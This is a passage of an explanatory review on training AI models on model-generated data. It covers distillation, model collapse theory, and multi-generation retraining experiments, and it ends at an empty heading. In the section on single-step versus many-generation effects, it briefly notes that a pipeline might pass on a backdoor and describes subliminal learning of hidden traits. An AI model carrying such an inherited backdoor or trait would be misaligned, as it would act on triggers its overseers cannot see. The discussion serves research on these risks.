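# Risks of training AI models on model-generated data

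## How models come to learn from other models' outputs

Synthetic data is training data that a model produced. It can be text, images, sound, computer code, or a judgment about which of two answers is better. Large AI developers now use synthetic data at every stage of training, and they also collect some unintentionally from web pages that people wrote with a chatbot. Training on synthetic data makes models more capable, but a new model can also pick up the errors, biases and habits of the model that produced its data, and repeating the process can cause models to lose rare knowledge.

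### What a generative model learns

A generative model learns a probability distribution. For text, this distribution would give the probability of every possible sentence, based on how often people write it. Nobody could list all these probabilities, so the model approximates the distribution from examples. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the aim as p_θ(x) ≈ p_data(x), where p_θ is the model's distribution, p_data is the unknown distribution behind the examples, and θ stands for the model's weights, its adjustable numbers. Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. To generate text, the software draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the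 text and repeats.

Common material accounts for most of the probability in real data. The rest is the tail, which includes obscure facts, minority dialects and kinds of image that few people post. Errors in the tail are easy to miss because they have little effect on averages. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, therefore distinguish population risk (a model's expected loss over all real data) from tail risk (its expected loss on low-probability data alone), which can get worse while population risk holds steady.

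Developers set a model's weights in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pretraining as a stage lasting weeks or months, in which a model works through billions or trillions of examples. The result is a base model, which matters for inheritance because two models can have it as a common ancestor, if developers fine-tuned both from the same starting weights. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from people's preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, but it often comes from another model.

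### What developers disclose, and why they do it

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a well-documented example, by the field's standards, of a model trained on other models' outputs. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company generated training data with three of its earlier models, GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and with specialised internal and third-party models. The synthetic data includes text, images, video and audio. OpenAI says it used synthetic data because some domains, languages, tasks and formats have too little specialised data. The summary omits how much of the training data was synthetic.

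The EU's AI Act requires these documents, which follow the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 is vaguer than OpenAI's. It lists types of model as the source of synthetic text and images, and adds that some of the data came from Anthropic models not on the market. This vagueness is fairly typical. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AIAL, a research group that audits these filings, gave most of them a C for transparency and between C-minus and D for usefulness. It found unclear language about synthetic data even though the template has fields for it.

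Training text is scarce in general as well as in particular areas. The magazine Communications of the ACM reported that researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies AI trends, have predicted that developers will run out of new text between 2026 and 2032. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) addresses the same limit on what crawlers can collect with a 486-billion-token dataset of rephrased web text.

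The other reason developers train on model outputs is that doing so can improve benchmark scores. The chipmaker Nvidia also trains open models, and its *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a controlled test in which engineers continued a model's pretraining for 100 billion tokens with synthetic questions and answers in the mix. The score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, rose from 30.8 to 41.9. The coding score rose from 73.2 to 75.1, and the mathematics score barely changed. Nvidia had seeded the questions from the training portions of public question sets, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the question format. An eleven-point gain is still large, and it explains why developers keep using synthetic data despite warnings about it.

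### The routes into training

The most direct route is to have a model write the training data. Usually the model rephrases a human document, for example by turning a web page into a textbook passage or a list of questions and answers. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, report more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for a family of open models, about 6.5 trillion of them from rephrased web documents. For comparison, the largest model in the family trained on 17 trillion tokens.

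Models also translate existing text. Natural text is scarce in many Indian languages, so Nvidia's engineers had models translate English documents into 22 of them, which produced about 2.83 trillion tokens, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Developers can generate far more text than a model trains on, and the training run set aside only 10 billion tokens for Indian-language text, natural and synthetic combined. Rephrasing and translation have one safety advantage over writing from a bare prompt, because someone can compare each output with its source document.

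In distillation, the most technically elaborate of these routes, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. (More loosely, "teacher" can mean any model that produces training data, and "student" any model trained on that data.) Distillation has three forms, which differ in where the text comes from and what the student is trained to match.

In distillation on sampled text, a teacher model writes responses and a student model trains on them as it would on any other text. This requires only the teacher's text, so it works even with a competitor's product. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 such examples. Nvidia used outside teachers for its reasoning data: Kimi K3 for mathematics and science, DeepSeek V4 Pro for proofs and GLM-5.2 for competitive programming.

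Distillation on output probabilities gives the student more information per token than training on sampled text. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". A sampled response shows the student one word, probably "Canberra". The teacher's full distribution might put Canberra at 93%, Sydney at 4% and other cities lower, so the student also learns which wrong answers are more plausible. If q(a) is the teacher's probability for token a and π(a) the student's, training minimises −Σ q(a) log π(a), summed over the vocabulary. This loss is smallest when the two distributions match. The training text can be entirely human-written, since the teacher only has to supply probabilities for it.

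Even distillation on a teacher's probabilities can lose information about rare tokens. When Nvidia distilled its smaller Lightning model on a trillion tokens, the engineers kept separate probabilities only for the teacher's 128 top-scoring tokens at each position and pooled all the others into a single remainder. To give rare tokens some signal, they mixed in ordinary next-token training on the actual text, with a weight of 0.1 against 0.9 for the teacher's probabilities.

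The third form, on-policy distillation, works on the student's own attempts. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give the motive. Once in use, a student continues from its own earlier words, and after one wrong step it is in territory that the teacher's tidy examples never visit. In the worst case, the cost of small imitation errors grows with the square of the length of the response. So the student writes, and the teacher grades each token. In Nvidia's version the grade is

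log (teacher's probability) − log (student's probability).

A positive grade makes the token more likely next time, and a negative grade makes it less likely. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the grade is about −2.3. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compares the approaches experimentally, using the same loss in both conditions and changing only which model generates the training text.

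An on-policy student can therefore learn from a teacher without training on any text the teacher wrote. The grade pulls the student towards the teacher whether or not the answer is right, and Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher can mislead when it has to continue from a student's mistake.

A model's judgments can also enter training by themselves, as labels or filters. For twelve of the 22 languages in the translation project, the model that translated each document also scored the translation from 0 to 100. Those that scored 75 or more were kept, and the rest were rewritten and checked again. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* acknowledges that a model scoring its own translations may favour them. In reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged whether answers in mathematics and science were correct.

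Models that judge training data make mistakes. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that Nvidia's quality classifiers gave high scores to some translated pages with no informational value, such as advertisements and everyday chat. The engineers noticed only after training had begun. A model that filters text badly is harder to spot than one that writes badly, because its errors only change which human or synthetic sentences are kept and don't produce strange new ones.

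The last route is accidental. People have posted chatbot text online since late 2022, and the crawlers that gather web pages for training collect it. The crawled data for GPT-6 Astra run to about May 2026 and those for Claude Opus 5 to July 2026, well into the period when AI text was common, though how common is hard to measure. Developers cannot easily screen it out because no detector reliably separates machine text from human text. People tend to post the better outputs and throw away the nonsense, which lessens the problem, as the Oxford computer scientist Yarin Gal pointed out to Communications of the ACM.

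### One step and many generations

Much of the discussion conflates what a student model learns from its teacher in a single step with what happens over many generations. A generation is one round in which a model trains and then produces training data for the next model.

Model collapse is the decline of models over repeated rounds of training on model outputs. It can happen even when the first model makes no mistakes and no single round looks alarming. If a fact appears in one out of 10,000 documents, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 10,000 new documents, there is about a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. In that case, a model trained only on the new documents never sees the fact, and later rounds have no data to recover it from. This example is simplified, since a real model may sometimes reconstruct a fact it never saw.

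How bad this gets depends on what happens to the old data. Developers can "replace" it, training each generation only on the newest output, or "accumulate" it, adding the new output to everything that came before. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares the two mathematically for linear models, which are simple enough to allow exact answers. Error on test data grows in proportion to the number of generations under replace, but stays below a fairly small constant under accumulate, however long the process runs. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that many prominent collapse studies assume replace, and that no serious developer deletes all its human data.

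They are right about pretraining, but later stages are messier. When Nvidia changed its main reasoning teacher to Kimi K3, it kept its mathematics and science problems but regenerated the worked solutions. Neither scheme describes this well, because the replacement was confined to one part of the data and used a new teacher from another company.

Training just once on another model's outputs raises different concerns. Xie and Hu point out that a trait can pass from teacher to student with no loss of performance, and that it may be harmless or harmful, whereas collapse always means decline. Their example is subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to it. Gal told Communications of the ACM that collapse does not threaten models that use synthetic data only once, such as a cancer detector whose makers added synthetic images to a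 small set of medical images. Even without collapse, such a detector could still inherit a bias from the image generator.

So evidence about model collapse does not settle whether models inherit traits from other models, or vice versa. A pipeline that accumulates data and never collapses might still pass on a backdoor, and a student model that inherits no harmful traits might still be the last in a chain of models whose outputs have lost dialects. Xie and Hu leave to future research whether traits survive several rounds of distillation.

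### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have used six kinds of study to investigate these questions. Comparing the results takes some care because papers sometimes use the same term to mean different things. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, some of which conflict, so interpreting a result about collapse requires knowing what the researchers measured.

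| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Why an effect arises, and under which conditions it must or cannot occur | Very simple models; assumptions such as deleting all earlier data |
| Many-generation experiments | How quality and diversity change from round to round | Small models, and often a replace set-up that developers do not use |
| Teacher-student experiments | What one step passes on, with a control group to isolate the cause | Researchers usually plant the trait, and may plant it more strongly than ordinary training would |
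| Studies of model internals | Which weights or activations carry an effect | Findings may not hold for other models |
| Observation of released models and the web | What happens outside the laboratory | Developers disclose little, and many causes change at once |
| Tests of safeguards | Whether a particular measure reduces a particular harm | Success against a known problem says little about unknown ones |

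## What theory predicts for repeated training on generated data

Theorists study repeated training with models far simpler than a large language model, such as a table of frequencies, a bell curve or a straight-line fit. They can work out exactly what happens to these simple models after a thousand generations, an experiment that would be too expensive to run on a large language model. Their predictions range from certain collapse to a small, bounded loss. Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the source and amount of data in each round.

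### Where the errors come from

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trace the decline to three kinds of error. They think the main one arises because a finite sample can miss rare things by chance. Only unlimited data would remove this error.

Limited model capacity is another source of error. A single bell curve cannot represent data with two separate peaks, no matter how many examples it is fitted to. If this were the only error, it would arise only in the first generation, because every later model could copy a single bell curve perfectly. The remaining source is imperfect training. The procedure that sets the weights may fail to find the best ones even when the data are unlimited and the model is large enough.

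Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses the tails of the distribution, from late collapse, in which its outputs barely resemble the original data and usually vary much less.

### Two worked examples

A model can be as simple as a table of category frequencies. Each generation draws 1,000 samples from the previous table and counts them to make a new one. A category with probability 0.001 has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of vanishing in the first round, and it can never come back. The chance that it has vanished rises to about 53% after two rounds and 84% after ten.

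Because the sampling is unbiased, the category's frequency, averaged over many runs, stays at 0.001. Increases in some runs offset its loss in others. This makes the frequency a martingale. Within each run, frequencies change at random until only one category remains. Each category's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability, which is 0.001 for this category.

Total collapse of this kind can take a very long time. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the expected number of rounds before it happens is proportional to the number of samples multiplied by the entropy of the starting distribution, a measure of its variety. They estimate that with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset. This is reassuring about total collapse but much less so about the loss of rare categories. A category's risk of vanishing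 depends on its expected number of copies, so a category with one expected copy is as likely to vanish from a quadrillion samples as from a thousand.

The other standard example is a bell curve, or Gaussian, with a mean and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Each round draws 100 samples from the current curve and fits a new one by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those samples most probable. This method measures the spread around the samples' own mean. The samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate comes out slightly low on average:

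expected new variance = (1 − 1/100) × old variance = 0.99 × old variance.

After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99^100 of the original, or about 37%. A typical run ends lower, at about 13%, because a few runs with large variances raise the average.

The standard correction for this bias is to divide the sum of squared distances by 99 instead of 100, which keeps the expected variance constant. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Chance errors multiply from round to round, and a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original variance. The variance therefore shrinks in most runs, while ever fewer runs with enormous variances keep the average constant. With the correction, a typical run has only about 36% of its original variance after 100 rounds.

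Larger samples slow the process. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models on their own Data* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for bell curves in any number of dimensions, the expected spread shrinks at least geometrically, by a factor that approaches 1 as the samples grow.

### Replacing and accumulating in linear regression

Both examples discard the old data. The linear-regression proof in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* shows why keeping it limits the error. The real data follow y = x·w* + noise, where x is a list of d numbers, w* is the list of true weights and the noise has variance σ². The first model fits T real examples by least squares and gets the weights w* + e₁, where e₁ is the error caused by the noise. This model then labels the same T inputs, with fresh noise of the same variance, and the next model learns from those labels.

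If each batch replaces the last, the second model recovers the first model's weights plus an error of its own, w* + e₁ + e₂. By round n the weights are w* + e₁ + … + eₙ. The errors are independent, so their expected squares add up:

error under replace = V × n, where V = σ²d/(T − d − 1).

V is the first model's expected squared error. The tenth model's error is ten times as large.

Under accumulation, the n-th model trains on n batches of equal size, and its estimate is the average of what the batches would give separately. The earlier batches together give the previous model's weights. The newest batch alone would give those same weights plus eₙ. Averaging therefore adds only eₙ/n to the previous weights, and the squared error grows by V/n²:

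error under accumulate = V × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, no matter how many rounds follow.

Accumulation keeps the real data and also enlarges the dataset. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* separates these effects with an intermediate case, in which the developer discards all old data but generates n times as much data for round n. The error is then V × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which grows without limit, about as fast as the logarithm of n. With n² times as much data in round n, the error would stay bounded even without real data, because the sum is the same as under accumulation. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, similarly finds that collapse occurs in regression and bell curves unless the data grow fast enough or the developer retains them. Ott also extends earlier results about averages to almost every individual run.

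*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends the bound beyond straight-line fits to a large family of standard statistical models, including logistic regression, provided the datasets are large. The proof assumes that the model family includes the true relationship between inputs and outputs, and that the inputs always come from a known distribution, so the models only have to learn the outputs. In effect, the result covers only errors from finite samples, not those from limited model capacity or imperfect training.

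The error is bounded, but its limit is 64% above the error of a model trained once on the real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise argues that accumulation brings in so much synthetic data that the final model does worse than one trained on real data alone.

### Keeping a fixed share of real data

A developer could also mix some real data into every round. In the regression model, this stops the error from growing indefinitely. Suppose 10% of each round's T examples are fresh real ones and the rest come from the previous model. The new model then keeps 90% of the old error, so 81% of the squared error carries over, and each round adds a new V. The squared error levels off at V/(1 − 0.81), about 5.3 times V.

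| Data used in round n | Error after 10 rounds (in units of V) | After 100 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| T examples, all from the previous model | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| n × T examples, all from the previous model | 2.9 | 5.2 | No limit |
| T examples, 10% fresh real data | 4.6 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| All data so far, T added each round | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

Accumulation has the lowest error, even though only 1% of its data are real by round 100, because it trains on 100 times as much data. A developer with a fixed budget cannot do this. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a compromise in which each model trains on a fixed-size sample of all the accumulated data. Error seemed to level off in experiments with this method, but they knew of no proof that it does.

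Bertrand and colleagues look for a guarantee that covers more complicated generative models. If λ is the ratio of synthetic to real data, they prove that retraining is stable when

λ(1 + Lε/a) < 1/2.

Here ε is the gap between the real data and the best model the family can represent, a measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from their best values, and L measures how much that sharpness depends on the data. If the family can represent the data perfectly, ε = 0 and the condition becomes λ < 1/2, so at least two-thirds of the mix must be real. The first model must also start close to the best weights.

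The two-thirds condition is sufficient but not necessary, as Schaeffer and colleagues stress, so failing to meet it does not mean a model will collapse. Bertrand and colleagues' own image model, trained on an even mix of real and generated data, stayed close to the quality achieved with real data. A more serious reservation is that the proof assumes each model continues training from its predecessor's weights. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no frontier model trained that way.

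*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) studies a simple statistical model of language and considers only finite-sample error. In this model, training on synthetic data alone always leads to collapse. A developer who mixes in real data must still limit the amount of synthetic data to stay close to the original distribution. Xie and Hu likewise conclude that the safe share of synthetic data has an upper limit that varies with the task. None of this work gives a percentage that developers could use in every case.

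### When more data stops helping

Developers plan training runs with scaling laws, formulas for how error falls as data and model size increase. *A Tale of Tails*, a 2024 paper by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, examines how synthetic data can change these laws even in a single round of training. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* summarises that paper.

Suppose the i-th most common fact has a probability proportional to 1/i², and a student model knows every fact it has seen at least once. After T real examples, its error (the probability that it meets a fact it doesn't know) is about 0.69/√T, so four times the data halves the error. Now suppose the student trains only on the output of a teacher model that has lost everything beyond the 1,000 most common facts. The missing facts make up about 0.06% of the probability, so the student's error can't fall below that, however much of the teacher's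 output it sees. A student trained on real data reaches the same error after about 1.3 million examples and keeps improving.

Dohmatob and colleagues find a transition that depends on the amount of real data relative to the missing tail. Enough real data overcomes the problem, but synthetic data alone can never restore the original scaling law.

*Strong Model Collapse*, a later paper by Dohmatob and others, is more pessimistic about mixing real and synthetic data. It says collapse persists "as long as the fraction of training data which is synthetic does not vanish," in a passage quoted by Schaeffer and colleagues. In one of its examples, cited in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a synthetic share of 1% was enough to cause collapse in a small GPT-2 model trained on children's stories.

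Regression again shows how even a small share of generated labels can matter. Suppose a share s of the labels come from a teacher whose weights are wrong by a fixed amount δ, and the student cannot tell which labels those are. With unlimited data, the student's weights converge to w* + sδ, and its squared error converges to s² times the teacher's. On real data alone, the error would go to zero. Any fixed share of generated labels therefore leaves some error that more data cannot remove, but the remaining error may be small. It is a quarter of the teacher's error at a 50% share and a ten-thousandth at 1%, which a developer might never notice.

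This result is compatible with the accumulation bound because the two use different baselines and make different assumptions about the teacher. In the accumulation proof, larger batches make every teacher more accurate, and the baseline is the first model in the chain. *Strong Model Collapse* holds the teacher's flaws fixed while the student's data grow, and its baseline is a student trained only on real data. A developer who generates text with an existing model and then trains a much larger one on a mix of real and generated text is closer to the second situation.

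The way a teacher model generates data also affects how flawed the data are. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* tested one round of large-scale training and found no sign of collapse with rephrased web text at foreseeable scales, but textbook-style synthetic data did show patterns like those the theory predicts. The difference may be because a rephrased document keeps much of its human source, including rare facts.

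### Diffusion models

Most of these results concern regression or simple distributions. In 2026 theorists extended them to diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. At each noise level a network estimates the score, which is the direction to change the image to make it more probable.

Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, consider repeated training in which a share α of each round's data is fresh and real. When the network's errors are small, the contribution of an error from m rounds ago shrinks by a factor of (1 − α)^(2m), as in the regression example. After ten rounds, 12% of an error's original contribution remains with 10% real data, and about one millionth remains with 50%. If every round adds new errors of a steady size, the total cannot fall to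 zero. These results require accurate scores, and the amount of data needed for that may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

A companion paper by the same three researchers, *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), removes the learning errors altogether and still finds drift. The score becomes numerically unstable as the noise approaches zero, so engineers stop the process slightly early, at some time t₀ > 0. This leaves a trace of noise in every sample. The next model learns the trace as if it belonged to the data, then adds its own. The chain converges to a fixed mixture:

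- a share α of the mixture is real data blurred once,
- a share α(1 − α) is real data blurred twice,
- a share α(1 − α)² is real data blurred three times, and so on.

As α approaches zero, the limit approaches pure noise.

Fine detail loses the most strength. The researchers split the distribution into components of increasing fineness, as a sound can be split into low and high notes. For α = 0.1 and t₀ = 0.01, their formula implies that a coarse component of degree 2 keeps about 91% of its strength and a fine one of degree 20 keeps about 49%. They prove that moving the stopping time towards zero over the rounds eliminates the compounding in the ideal case. It is less clear whether engineers can do this in practice, since they stop early to avoid the instability near zero.

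### Biased selection

The theory so far assumes that developers train on everything the model generates. In practice, developers filter this data, and many researchers see filtering as a remedy. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) show in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* how filtering can backfire when the filter's standard is too narrow. They consider a hospital or bank that cannot pool its records with others and judges synthetic data by its own unrepresentative cases.

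In one model, the data form a bell curve and accumulate from round to round. Without a filter, this is safe. With 100 samples per round, a formula from earlier work by Kazdan and colleagues puts the long-run expected variance at about 98% of the original. But if a filter keeps only the samples closest to a preferred point, the mean moves to that point and the variance falls to zero, even though the real data are never deleted.

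Suppose a filter keeps the half of the samples nearest the centre of a bell curve. Those samples have only 14% of the curve's variance. As filtered batches accumulate in the training pool, the pool's variance falls, so the next model produces less varied samples, and the filter trims them again. After 100 rounds of large batches, the pool has about 2% of its original variance. The decline follows a power law, fast at first and then slow, so a developer who measured diversity only in later rounds might think it had stabilised.

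The proof assumes a bell curve and a filter with a single ideal point. A test suite that accepts any correct program is a different kind of filter. A reference set that covers the whole distribution avoids the problem in theory, but the institutions Qiao and colleagues worry about don't have one.

### How little real data can be enough

The most optimistic result is for exponential families, a broad class of statistical models that includes bell curves, frequency tables and the Poisson distribution for counts. In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) confirm that these models collapse when they learn only from their own samples by maximum likelihood, but show that adding one outside observation in each round can prevent this, however many synthetic samples are used with it. ICTP, Marsili's institute, reports that *Physical Review Letters* published a version in 2026 with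 a fourth author, Di Sarra.

One outside observation among a million synthetic samples has no visible effect in a single round of training, but its effect accumulates when every round includes one. With M synthetic samples per round, chance moves the model's parameters by about 1/√M in a random direction, while the outside observation pulls them by about 1/M towards the truth. Because the random steps largely cancel, both effects reach a size of about 1 after M rounds, and increasing M slows them equally.

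King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism* presents this as a principle for building future AI. The result is real, but a model can avoid collapse and still be inaccurate. Without outside data, a Poisson model of a count whose true mean is 10 eventually reaches a mean of zero and stays there. With one real count per round, its mean keeps fluctuating around 10 with a standard deviation of about 2.2, which is as accurate as averaging two real counts.

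A prior, a built-in preference for certain parameter values, can also prevent collapse in some of these models, but the one Jangjoo and colleagues tried in the Poisson case did not. They also acknowledge that large neural networks, which have enormous numbers of parameters, operate in a very different regime from the one they analysed.

### Eight definitions of collapse

Some of the dispute over whether collapse is inevitable turns out to be about the word. The eight definitions that Schaeffer and colleagues found in the literature fall roughly into three groups:

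- **Error on real data.** Average error rises catastrophically, rises at all compared with training on real data, or rises without limit over the rounds.
- **The shape of the distribution.** Variance shrinks to zero, whole clusters of data vanish or blur together, the tail disappears, or the model starts producing things that the real distribution never contained.
- **The value of more data.** The scaling law changes.

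One result can meet some of these definitions but not others. Schaeffer and colleagues describe an experiment in which an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* interpreted the same graph as showing that collapse had been avoided, because the error had stopped rising.

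For the bell curve, Shumailov and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance between the original curve and later fitted curves grows without limit under the corrected variance estimate, which divides by 99 instead of 100. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this growth comes from the mean drifting from its original value, not from the vanishing tails. Under plain maximum likelihood, which divides by 100, the mean moves less as the variance shrinks, and the expected squared distance never exceeds twice the original variance. The variance shrinks toward zero under both estimates.

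Schaeffer and colleagues weigh the studies by how closely they match actual pretraining, where datasets accumulate and their quality improves. On that basis, they expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in average error. They expect models to lose some of the tail of the data distribution, but consider it unclear how much and how fast. They accept that others may dispute their choice of conditions or care more about stages other than pretraining.

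Their forecast about average error has good support from the accumulation results. They found no theory connecting the loss of the tail to how data build up over time. In the frequency-table example, accumulation means that a category in the retained real data can become rarer but never reach zero. This protection is limited, because a pool can retain every real example and still lose almost all of its variance, as Qiao and colleagues' filter shows.

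## Experiments that retrain language models over many generations

Nobody can calculate exactly how a language model will change over ten rounds of training on its own text, so researchers run the rounds and measure the result. The experiments largely confirm the theory that average error climbs when developers discard old data and stays bounded when they keep it. The experiments also show that a model can lose much of its vocabulary and grammar while common diversity scores hold steady or improve.

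### The founding experiment

Shumailov and colleagues released the best-known experiment of this kind as a preprint in 2023 and published it in *Nature* in 2024. They started with OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million weights, and fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. This gave them a synthetic dataset as large as the original, on which they trained the next model. They continued to generation 9 and repeated the experiment five times.

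Their main measure was perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts real text. If the model gives the N actual tokens of a test text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_N)/N).

Fine-tuning lowered OPT-125m's perplexity on the Wikipedia test articles from 115 to 34, which means that its predictions were then, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 34 equally likely tokens. Shumailov and colleagues report that perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher in later models trained only on generated text. Those models still predicted the articles much better than the model had before fine-tuning, so they had kept part of what the first fine-tuned model learned.

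When the researchers mixed a random tenth of the original data into every round, the damage was minor. However, they also trained those models for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the original data.

The researchers used the first model, trained on real articles, to score its successors' text and see how the spread of outputs changed. Later generations produced more passages that the first model found highly predictable, along with a growing minority that it would almost never have written. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, generation 0 wrote about Revival architecture, with some muddled dates. Generation 5 produced a list of languages, and generation 9 a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Penalising repetition did not help, and doubled the perplexity compared with the original runs.

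The jackrabbit text is an example of late collapse. In early collapse, a model loses the tail of the data distribution, which barely affects its average perplexity. Shumailov told Gizmodo that models at this early stage lose "performance on minority data".

### Why some models collapse faster

The method of generating text strongly affects how quickly models collapse. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which keeps only the five most probable continuations at each step and so discards unusual wording before any retraining. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) tested several generation methods over ten rounds in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*. In their GPT-2 runs, the variety of word sequences fell under every method except plain random sampling, where it rose even as perplexity got worse.

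Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, fine-tuned GPT-2, a 124-million-weight model from OpenAI, on its own text for nine rounds. Perplexity on an unseen Jane Austen novel rose by a factor of 3.8 under plain sampling, and by a factor of 22 when the training text came only from the most probable tokens, those that together make up 80% of the probability. In a related comparison of four set-ups, perplexity rose least, by a factor of 1.6, when a tenth of the training text was real, although those models also trained for more steps.

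Training on predictable text seems to harm models even when people wrote the text. *Learning by Surprise* (2024) took 10,000 human-written and 10,000 generated documents, sorted each set into ten groups by perplexity, and fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama2-7B on each group. Generated documents caused more collapse overall, but within both sets the most predictable documents did the most damage.

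Some of the fastest collapses have a software cause. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, fine-tuned StableLM-2-1.6B on its own text for three rounds and tracked the share of four-word sequences that were unique. That share fell from 0.98 to 0.15 when they used the same random seed in every round, but only to 0.95 when they changed the seed. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, a shared seed gives every request in a batch the same random draws. Reusing the seed repeats those draws in the next round, so phrases that were overproduced by chance in one round become even more common in the next. Liu and Han found signs of this fault in data released with one peer-reviewed study of collapse. The fault cannot explain the founding experiment's results, because that experiment used beam search, which involves no random draws.

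### Replacing, accumulating and training on a fixed budget

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of handling the data in *Collapse or Thrive*. In their language-model experiments, they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights on about 12,500 pairs of instructions and responses.

- **Replace.** Loss on real test data (the logarithm of perplexity) climbed over the rounds at all three sizes.
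- **Accumulate.** Loss stayed stable.
- **Accumulate with a fixed budget.** Each model trained on a constant-size sample of the growing pool. Loss rose more slowly than under replace and usually levelled off, at a higher value than under full accumulation.

The third scheme is closest to how models are trained in practice. The same ordering held in four other settings, including a small language model pretrained on children's stories.

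Kazdan and colleagues also fine-tuned the smallest Gemma model on many combinations of real and synthetic data, and found that both the amount of real data and its share of the mix mattered. Adding roughly 1,000 synthetic examples improved the model when there were 1,024 real examples or fewer, but with more real data, synthetic examples almost always made it worse. In some cases, removing all the synthetic data improved the model more than doubling the real data did.

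They conclude that collapse seems unlikely if synthetic data builds up alongside a continuing supply of real data. Their results support this if collapse means, as they define it, decline until the model is useless. But they measured only average loss, so they did not test how well the models handle the tail of the distribution.

### Models that train on each other's outputs

Text on the web comes from many models, so a new model is likely to train on its competitors' outputs as well as its predecessors'. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, simulated this with pairs of models. They fine-tuned one copy of a base model on science questions and another on school mathematics problems, and trained both on the same collection of books. In each later round, half of each model's training data came from the original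 sets and half from text that the two models had just written. The base models were OPT-350m and two sizes of Llama 3.2, and the experiments lasted 8 to 15 rounds.

Each model improved at the other's subject. In the OPT pair, the mathematics model's loss on science questions fell from 5.1 to 3.5, and the science model's loss on mathematics fell from 3.1 to 1.8. Neither got worse at its own subject. Pairs that trained only on generated text also learned from each other, but the mathematics model's loss on mathematics rose from 1.8 to 2.2. Without any exchange, neither model improved at the other's subject.

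The models also grew more alike. Vu and colleagues converted the outputs of a Llama pair into numerical representations of their meaning and compared them on a scale where 1 is the closest match. On science prompts, similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 with the exchange and fell to 0.70 without it. Some of this rise is probably because both models learned science, which should make their answers similar. On the books, similarity rose from 0.50 to 0.64 with the exchange, but it reached 0.59 without it, so most of that convergence came from training on the same human text.

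Differences between models can slow collapse. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided wikitext2 among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model, then pooled and redistributed their outputs in each round. A single model trained on all the data did best over the first two or three rounds, but four models did best over ten. With a larger base model, the single model collapsed more severely and the advantage of using several models grew. Hodel and West think models with different training data correct each other's errors. If so, the convergence that Vu and colleagues observed could gradually weaken this protection.

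### How researchers measure rare knowledge

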